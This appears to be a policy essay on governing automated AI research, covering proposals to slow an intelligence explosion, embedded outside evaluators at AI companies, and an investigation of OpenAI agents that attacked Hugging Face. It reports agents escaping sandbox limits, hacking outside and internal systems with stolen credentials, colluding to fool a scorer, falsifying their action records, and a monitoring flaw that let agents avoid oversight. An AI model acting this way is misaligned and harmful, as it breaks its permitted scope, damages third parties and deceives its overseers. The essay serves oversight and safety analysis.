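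Bodkin and colleagues also object that most of the indicators show automation only after it has happened, and that nobody has said what value should make a company stop. Chan, Padarath and colleagues had already conceded the first point. They also warned that if a single task that only people can do were holding back progress, automating it could set off a dramatic acceleration and hardly move the indicators.

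Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" as a remedy. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understood it well enough, work on it would stop until someone did. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. The audits would give governments a clear trigger for intervening, which the September paper lacks. But a team can understand its code thoroughly and still build a dangerous model, and the audits would not require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can yet do that well. Bodkin and colleagues quote a researcher who described the general difficulty in a survey: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an explosion.

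Pistillo and colleagues think that the most familiar indicators also have little use left. AI already writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts, so that figure can't rise much further. They propose planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. They would also time the response to a warning. In one incident, OpenAI's software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 warnings would take about two years to read, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

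Visibility alone would not stop an escaping AI. Reports might show that attempts were becoming more frequent, and an on-site auditor might notice one sooner than an official reading quarterly returns, but somebody else would have to act. Testing before internal use could do more, because it could keep a dangerous model off a company's systems. To do that, evaluators would need the power to delay the model's use and tests that the model could not recognise as tests. The September paper suggests the testing but does not say what should happen when a model fails.

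### Steering and constraint

Under the second priority, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could attach conditions to further development, such as robust monitoring of automated research, consultation with a wider range of people, and limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. Two of the co-authors, Eth and Davidson, had made a stricter proposal in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which recommended that robust technical safeguards come before the automation of AI research. By September 2026, automation was well under way, and safeguards had become one of several requirements for governments to consider.

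Chan and colleagues call the limit on capabilities a "speed limit" in the summary they published with the paper. It is the boldest item on the list and the hardest to carry out. A regulator would need an agreed measure of capability, but according to the paper's Supplementary Materials, nobody knows how to combine gains in efficiency and ability into one measure of software quality. A regulator could use benchmark scores instead, but companies could then make unlimited progress on whatever the benchmarks left out. A cap on the total amount of computing hardware would not prevent a software-driven explosion, which needs no extra hardware.

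Bodkin and colleagues mention a more specific proposal by Eli Lifland and others, which would cap the compute that companies use for capabilities research and make them wait before using a new model in AI research. Both rules are easier to check than a limit on capability. Narayanan would regulate the closed loop, in which AI improves itself with no human involvement. He thinks this would be easier to regulate than compute or potential harm. He also thinks it is good that people have to do part of the work, because it keeps them in control. But a company could comply with such a rule by having someone approve work they had not understood. Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits to prevent this.

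Competition makes every limit harder to sustain, since a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop, before they need to sign an agreement, ways of checking whether others are keeping to it. A week before the paper, co-author Jack Clark summarised a strategy from the research organisation RAND in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). By his account, RAND also wants the US to build technology for verifying agreements and to gain more insight into the computing behind AI at home and abroad. However, RAND's stated aims include securing a geopolitical advantage for the US, which a rival might see as a reason to go faster.

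To reduce the risk of conflict, the paper suggests that countries share information about incidents, agree to report early warning signs, run war games, and make clear whether they would try to deter others from scaling up automated research. Governments could also use tax incentives, prizes, grants of compute or promises to buy a future product to steer AI towards safety research and treatments for neglected diseases.

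Chan and colleagues suggest that governments, AI companies and data centre operators prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads in an emergency. This would be less disruptive than shutting down a whole data centre, but the people giving the order would have to know which jobs to stop. Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that developers still have to build systems for sorting a company's compute by purpose. A pause also works only on computers that the operator controls. It could stop an agent that was still inside the data centre, if someone noticed in time, but not a copy already running elsewhere.

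Isolation offers the most direct protection against escape. The paper suggests that governments require certain tests and uses of automated research systems to take place in environments such as air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. This would make it much harder for an agent to attack another company or copy itself to the internet, and harder for thieves to steal the model. In their summary, Chan and colleagues leave out the word "certain" and ask that AI research and development take place in secure, isolated environments. That broader request could cover tens of thousands of agents that do everyday engineering, and isolating them would change how a company works rather than just cause the inconvenience of isolating a few dangerous tests.

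Even complete isolation would not break the misalignment cycle. If an agent corrupted its successor inside an isolated network, the successor would still leave the network when the company released it or put it to other uses. Someone would have to examine the training data, the scoring and the safety tests to catch the corruption, so the constraints still depend on the visibility that the paper puts first.

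### Adaptation

The third priority is for governments to write emergency plans for whatever the other measures fail to prevent, including disruption to the labour market, geopolitical instability and loss of control. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is an early step. It sets out possible futures to help policymakers plan, and carries a notice that it is not a statement of policy. The office developed its first scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025, which gives some idea of how much faster government would have to work. An emergency plan would also have to settle who may order an AI system shut down, how hospitals or banks would manage without it, and other practical questions.

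Governments could use AI in their own work to respond faster. Chan and colleagues specify that they should do so safely, but such use could worsen dangers the paper describes. A ministry that relies on AI to analyse a crisis is more exposed if the AI is misaligned, and automating the state is one of the ways in which checks on power could erode. To address these risks, the paper suggests that governments could require their AI systems to follow the law, publish the documents that set out how those systems should behave, and buy tools that help branches of government check one another. Citizens and civil society groups would get timely access to AI systems that could help them detect and challenge unlawful government uses of AI.

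Governments could also fund defences against misuse, such as better medical countermeasures for biological threats that AI helps to create. The paper proposes these as protection against malicious groups, but a treatment works no matter who released the virus. These defences are the most likely of all the proposals to remain useful after an AI has escaped. They would limit the damage but wouldn't bring the AI back under control. An emergency plan for loss of control would have to cover regaining it, and the paper doesn't describe what such a plan would contain.

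### What the paper leaves open

Most of the paper's measures are optional. Chan and colleagues write that policymakers "should urgently" obtain visibility and find ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, but should only "consider" reporting rules, capability limits, pauses and isolated networks. The stronger reporting and auditing rules would apply to companies at the frontier of automated AI research or above "some meaningful threshold", which the paper does not set. An endnote leaves the precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. This is a serious gap because the plan relies on governments to activate measures as evidence emerges. The 22 authors have different employers, and probably found it easier to agree on options than on specific numbers.

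Chan and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of constraints only briefly. They concede that constraints could delay progress, and that a government could abuse its powers by slowing research at every company except one it favours. They say policymakers should weigh these drawbacks against the risks of an unchecked explosion. This is a reasonable but incomplete response to the concern about delay. At ten times today's pace, a one-month pause would hold back what would now be ten months' worth of advances, possibly including medical cures, but would also give society a month to deal with changes that would otherwise have arrived all at once.

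The answer is weaker on abuse of power. Asking policymakers to weigh the risk does little good if they are the ones who might abuse the power. Published thresholds that applied to every company would leave officials less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions, but the paper doesn't mention any, which makes this problem worse. Reporting rules carry less of this risk because they don't stop anyone's research. That is a good reason to introduce them first and to demand stronger legal protections before giving anyone the power to order a pause.

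Much of the published criticism concerns the wider campaign to regulate or slow AI, not this paper. A common suspicion is that the leading companies want rules that only they can meet. Shortly before the paper came out, Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, argued for regulation but against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to the more cynical claim that the warnings are a ploy. He wrote that experts without ties to the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

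That is a good reply about motives, but sincere people can still write rules that suit them. The paper's details are somewhat reassuring, since its strictest reporting and auditing rules would apply to the leading companies and not to small competitors. But a speed limit could help the leaders by preventing companies that are behind from catching up.

In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubts that slowing AI to prevent an explosion is the right thing to debate. Pistillo and colleagues take a very different position, but they lend this doubt some support by arguing that agents could escape control, or corrupt their successors, at today's pace of progress. If so, a speed limit addresses only part of the problem, and incident reports, tests before internal use and isolated networks would be worth having even if r turned out to be below 1.

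Others think the options don't go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. That would leave governments no time to test indicators and negotiate thresholds. By December the companies were also asking for more than visibility. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for strict limits, all on the same day.

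## The companies' promise to let outside evaluators in

The plan Caswell described in October goes back to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted on 12 September 2026, about two weeks before Chan and colleagues published their paper. Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

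### What the chief executives promised

Amodei wants each frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to make its competitors do the same. He also wants companies in democratic countries, and eventually governments worldwide, to coordinate on the pace of AI. The evaluators would check that companies kept to an agreed pace.

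Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks. Amodei conceded the weakness of this: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Chan made much the same complaint to reporters in Washington, but it carries more weight coming from the head of one of the companies.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and also committed OpenAI to employee-like access. Other leaders expressed support but promised nothing as definite. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) quotes Elon Musk, who runs xAI, as saying "Dario is right", and reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind liked the direction but thought the details needed work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) also lists Microsoft's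 Satya Nadella among the general supporters, and credits only Amodei with promising an ongoing arrangement.

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) made the promise sound firmer than it was, since Amodei had called the access "ongoing". An ongoing arrangement has neither an end date nor a minimum term, and a unilateral commitment gives no other party the power to enforce it. Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is looser than Amodei's because an external auditor need not work inside the company.

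In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly answers this objection by appealing to governments, but the companies run the scheme until a government acts on his appeal.

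### What an evaluator can learn only from inside

Companies have mostly let outside evaluators test frontier models through an external interface, where the evaluators send tasks to a saved version of the model and study its responses. This can reveal a lot about what the model can do, especially when the company provides an unreleased model or one without its usual safeguards. It does not show what the company's own agents are allowed to do without approval, which of their actions the monitoring software covers, or how soon someone reads a warning.

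In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the company's offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. The tester found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that a program reads as it runs, made the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic could have built a replica for testers to use elsewhere, but the testers would have had trouble verifying that it matched the real system, and it would soon have gone out of date.

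Outsiders also cannot examine training through an interface. Anthropic has reported that a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's scratchpad, its private working notes, in 8% of episodes during one kind of training. A model rewarded for the contents of its notes may learn to write notes that look good, which makes them a worse guide to what it is doing. Someone who tests only the finished model may find nothing suspicious in its notes and have no way of knowing that they had affected rewards during training.

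Company statistics can also be true but misleading. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored, but its software for monitoring agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An evaluator with access to the live system could ask what the unmonitored traffic contained.

Working on-site does not guarantee this kind of access. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack while working from OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. Being there did make it easier for them to ask how OpenAI had assembled its datasets and to request a fuller set of transcripts.

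### How an embedded assessment could work

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has eight authors, five of whom list an affiliation with GovAI, where Chan and Manning also work. Charnock and colleagues discuss seven decisions that a company and its evaluators must make before they start: scope, information, duration, timing, terms, disclosure and escalation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also endorsed embedded assessments, but with minimum conditions it considers necessary for their credibility.

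They recommend that assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Evaluators could run harmful activity through the live monitoring system to see whether it raises a warning and whether the warning reaches a person in time. Anthropic concedes that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its system. Evaluators could also tell a capable model to try to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it. Only some of Anthropic's agents run in sandboxes, so evaluators would want to know what the others can access. To assess alignment, evaluators would check throughout a model's development for deception, or for high scores achieved without doing the task as intended.

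This minimum omits the speed of AI R&D automation, which Chan and colleagues most want governments to be able to see. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* includes it, alongside proposals to analyse companies' internal incidents and to find out whether agents could get away with serious harm. A company could therefore meet the minimum without letting anyone check whether an intelligence explosion had begun.

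Evaluators would gather information from the company's infrastructure, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving them the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators should also get anything further they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should tell them. This modest requirement is useful because evaluators can dispute or report a refusal that comes with a reason.

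An assessment could last for a fixed period, for as long as the evaluators need, or indefinitely. It could take place when the company chooses, on a regular schedule, after particular events, or without warning. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Companies constantly change their monitoring and their agents' permissions, so a finding from March may be wrong by June. A company that picks the dates can also tidy up beforehand, which is harder when the evaluators never leave. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic reviews where continuous assessment is not yet feasible.

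The companies and the evaluators should agree on terms before work begins, because it is much easier to settle what an evaluator may publish before anyone knows whether the findings are embarrassing. The terms should cover access rights, the handling of secrets, and the evaluators' independence and legal protection.

Disclosure could range from no report to a detailed one. Charnock and colleagues want detailed public reports at least quarterly, containing the evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations the company has not acted on. The company would see each report first and have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

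There is a strong case for publishing evidence as well as verdicts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, and that independent scientists cannot help set standards without the facts. Readers also need the evidence to judge whether an evaluator investigated thoroughly or went easy on the company.

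Cotra also thinks it is premature to talk about "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. This is a problem for Amodei's version of the evaluators' job, which begins with checking whether a company keeps its commitments, because a company can keep a vague commitment and still be dangerous. Cotra would have outside investigators work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and looking for evidence. To do this, they would need to be free to look at things the company has made no claims about.

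Finally, Charnock and colleagues propose that each company make a named senior employee responsible for responding to the evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The company would publish a plan for the recommendations it accepted and report on its progress. As the practice matures, evaluators would take particularly serious concerns to a government body if everything else had failed.

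### Why companies want limits

Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is more of a problem because it covers some of the data needed to estimate the returns to research effort, so a company can have a good commercial reason to withhold the most important evidence.

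Embedded evaluators see more secrets than remote ones do, some of them by accident. They may overhear a conversation, or an employee may tell them about a worry that never reached management. For evaluators, this is one of the advantages of working on site. Charnock and colleagues propose to contain the risk of leaks by limiting evaluators to the systems relevant to their work, logging what they do, issuing company-managed devices and screening whatever they take away. Other industries have managed this risk for years. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in lockable rooms at the banks they examine, with read-only access to the systems. Lawyers in patent cases read a rival's source code on secured computers and may not remove copies.

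Evaluators might also take what they learn to a competitor. Companies could vet them and make them wait before taking a job elsewhere in the industry. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. With a rule like that, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a researcher, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic before resigning from Anthropic in September.

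Some security concerns favour letting evaluators work on site. An evaluator who reads documents on a company laptop in a company office leaves thieves much less to steal. Remote testing often requires a company to send credentials over the internet, and the evaluator may not protect them well. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. It also sorts confidential information into six levels, as it explained in a separate account of its precautions (METR, 2026).

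The legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit, as happened to the bank Capital One when a federal court ordered it to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators warn the company about any legal demand for their notes, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. The company could also check a draft for factual errors and publish its own response.

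Charnock and colleagues also mention an exit clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish. This would be a mistake for any assessment the public is meant to rely on, since a company would be most tempted to leave when the findings were worst. They say that companies will largely have to accept the risk of bad publicity, because the purpose of an assessment is to find problems. But they also point out that a voluntary scheme lets companies avoid that risk by refusing to take part.

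The demand on company staff's time is the weakest reason to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators need equipment, clearance and people to answer their questions, but so do new employees. A standard contract and a single contact person at the company would reduce the work. The burden on evaluators is heavier, because few organisations can do these assessments and time spent inside one company leaves less for tests or research elsewhere. The investigation at OpenAI was supposed to take two days on site but took six.

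### What Anthropic had put into practice by December

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the first partnership under Amodei's commitment, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

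Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, despite saying that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The arrangement isn't unusual, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But financial auditors work to established standards, and an evaluator without any has more room to please the client.

METR's team started in October. Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk-assessment teams have, and encouraged staff to talk to them as colleagues. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* ("Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the bonnet with employee-level access"). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only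 in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

This was a real improvement on the terms of METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR had agreed to do before the October announcement. Under those terms, Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything it liked. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) reports that Anthropic made no redactions, but METR had no guarantee that it wouldn't.

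The table compares Amodei's commitment and the October terms with what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

| Decision | Recommendation | What Anthropic promised or agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Agent monitoring, agent controls and permissions, and model alignment | Safety practices and commitments, incidents, and alignment, including during training |
| Information | Same access as comparable staff, and a reason for any refusal | Internal tools roughly on a par with its own risk-assessment teams |
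| Duration | Continuous | "Ongoing" |
| Timing | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes | METR to assess incidents as well as general risks |
| Terms | Advance agreement on access, security, independence and legal protection | Redaction categories set in advance; evaluators should hold no Anthropic shares |
| Disclosure | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions | METR publishes its own findings; no veto; narrow redactions |
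| Escalation | A named executive, then the board or a similar body, eventually a government | Evaluators "report incidents" |

Anthropic's commitment comes closest to the recommendations on access and editorial control. It is weakest on escalation, because Amodei did not say who evaluators would report an incident to, or commit the company to responding. Altman's commitment to employee-like access answers the question about information but would leave OpenAI and its evaluators to settle the other six questions.

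The narrow right of redaction did not cover all of METR's work at Anthropic. For METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research there, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". These terms were much broader than those Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, and they applied to the central subject of the September paper. METR reported that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

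EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face. In the same article, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, cautioned that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. The size of the team also matters, because Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work inside the company in August, or about 5,000 for each person on a team of six.

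### What the companies still decide

Anthropic says outside evaluators should have expertise and should not own its shares or depend on it financially. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic itself applies them and decides whom to admit. METR says it is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, though AI companies also give it access to models and credit for running them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", partly because METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared building with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. The ties did not stop METR from finding serious flaws in Anthropic's monitoring in March, so Gyges's "No" goes too far. But the field is small, its members know each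 other, and a company that wanted a more lenient evaluator could look for one.

Anthropic also controls what the evaluators see, because it issues their equipment and grants their permissions. Even with the same access as Anthropic's internal risk assessors, METR would not see a sensitive project that the company kept from that team. A duty to explain refusals helps only if the evaluators know what to ask for.

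Gyges's best argument is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor over a bad report. Ending METR's access would embarrass Anthropic, particularly after such a public commitment, and that is a real deterrent for a company that markets itself on safety. The deterrent would be weaker in a crisis, or for a company with less of a reputation to lose.

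Even an evaluator with full access and freedom to publish could not stop a dangerous training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that at most AI companies an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but "cannot stop anything". They want a supervisor with the authority to halt a system, first under a contract with the company and later under law. Charnock and colleagues propose evaluators who would only pass on a warning and wait for an executive, a board or eventually an official to act.

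Amodei no longer wants to leave evaluators' access entirely to the companies' goodwill. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI. A law could require companies to admit evaluators, but its wording would determine whether a company could still pick them, limit what they see or send them away.

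## The investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack

At the end of July 2026, about six weeks before Amodei promised employee-like access, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to find out what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been trying to do. OpenAI was unusually cooperative, but it chose which dates the two groups could examine and kept the right to redact their report.

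### How the attack unfolded

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, and the agent must use it to obtain a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but let them install software through a shared internal service. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the attack that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

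During training runs in May, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other in the shared service and found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the service. A security alert the next day led responders to an ExploitGym run and to the agents' makeshift message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling the incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was.

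The agents were communicating again within about a day. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat by working out the flag for any task, according to METR's summary of the investigation. They could have submitted the flag and passed. However, they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to fool the one they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how it worked.

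On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to run their commands, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers, collected more credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

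Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI agent system and said the company had found no tampering with public models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. By then OpenAI's agents had turned to attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they eventually gained administrator control of a computing cluster. Their activity set off an alert on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in, and it told the public a day later.

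In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had "intentionally not enabled" its deployment safeguards so that it could measure the models' hacking ability. That aim does not explain why no software was monitoring the agents' reasoning, since alerting staff would not have lowered the agents' scores. OpenAI later explained that it had concentrated such monitoring on its internal coding agents. It estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

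### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR said the period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records it reviewed were from 7 July or later. With either starting date, the period left out the first message boards in May and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

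The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the models used, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, and cooperation between agents. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. METR had published its own ideas for such an investigation the day before. The agreed questions omitted three of its topics: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its response.

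METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for free. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR could describe the terms and say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. METR wrote that they had no effect except in the cases it marked.

### Three visits and a growing set of records

The planned two days at OpenAI became three visits, because the records the investigators first received were incomplete.

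| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 280 | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete record, and the discovery that agents had falsified parts of it |

OpenAI's researchers had compiled the early set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete it was, METR sampled messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. It could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then gave METR about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search that METR could inspect. METR already had some of them. This time, METR's AI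 tools found the exact action that produced the message for 93 of 100 sampled messages.

OpenAI deserves some credit for its cooperation. On 3 August, METR asked for broader records but said it could proceed without them if its report explained the gap. OpenAI first chose that option because collecting the data would take a long time, but later collected most of the records once the gap turned out to be large. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming.

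The episode also shows that a short assessment can miss important evidence. Had the investigators stopped after two days, they would have had only a small set of transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and would not have known that agents had falsified some of their records. This could have happened even if nobody at OpenAI was hiding anything.

### What the agents were trying to do

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An agent could have several motives, and understanding the scorer seemed to be the main one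 for about 60%.

Many agents also worked for what they called the "collective". One sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. It had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that might ruin the volunteers' chances of passing. One reluctant volunteer was told that it had already lost its chance of a good score and that the results could save hundreds of others, and it appears to have gone ahead.

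The agents developed rules about who could change shared files, a system of vetoes and, after a case of mistaken identity, digital signatures. These measures did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and carried it out when it heard nothing. METR thought the group had reached some milestones that a single agent could not have, but it never saw the group achieve its goal of fooling the scorer.

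The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

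OpenAI trains its models to delegate work to other agents and exchange information with them, and it believes the improvised message boards grew out of that training. The agents may have treated a request on the board much like a legitimate assignment from a colleague, rather than acting out of loyalty to other machines, though that would hardly make the behaviour safer.

### What they concealed, and from whom

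At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent falsified the record of a command or its result. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer. METR found only weak evidence that agents tried to hide from people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions of malicious changes to Hugging Face's code.

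METR's findings were narrower than Manning's later remark about modified reasoning transcripts. The agents falsified the record of their actions, but a search found no attempts to manipulate the record of their reasoning. This matters because METR inferred the agents' motives largely from that reasoning. The agents seemed to assume that the scorer would not read it, and agents that expected someone to read their reasoning might be less candid.

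### The AI tools that read the records

Most of the 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if they averaged one million tokens, a person working full-time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them. METR therefore had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and its staff checked excerpts by hand.

The tools made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified commands. A later search, designed to find them, still missed the ones from the agent that had started the message board. The tools also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

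A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent title. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI reviewer to look again, and that reviewer suggested the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

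GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack. METR did not notice the model lying about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. Using another company's model might have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let that model read confidential records.

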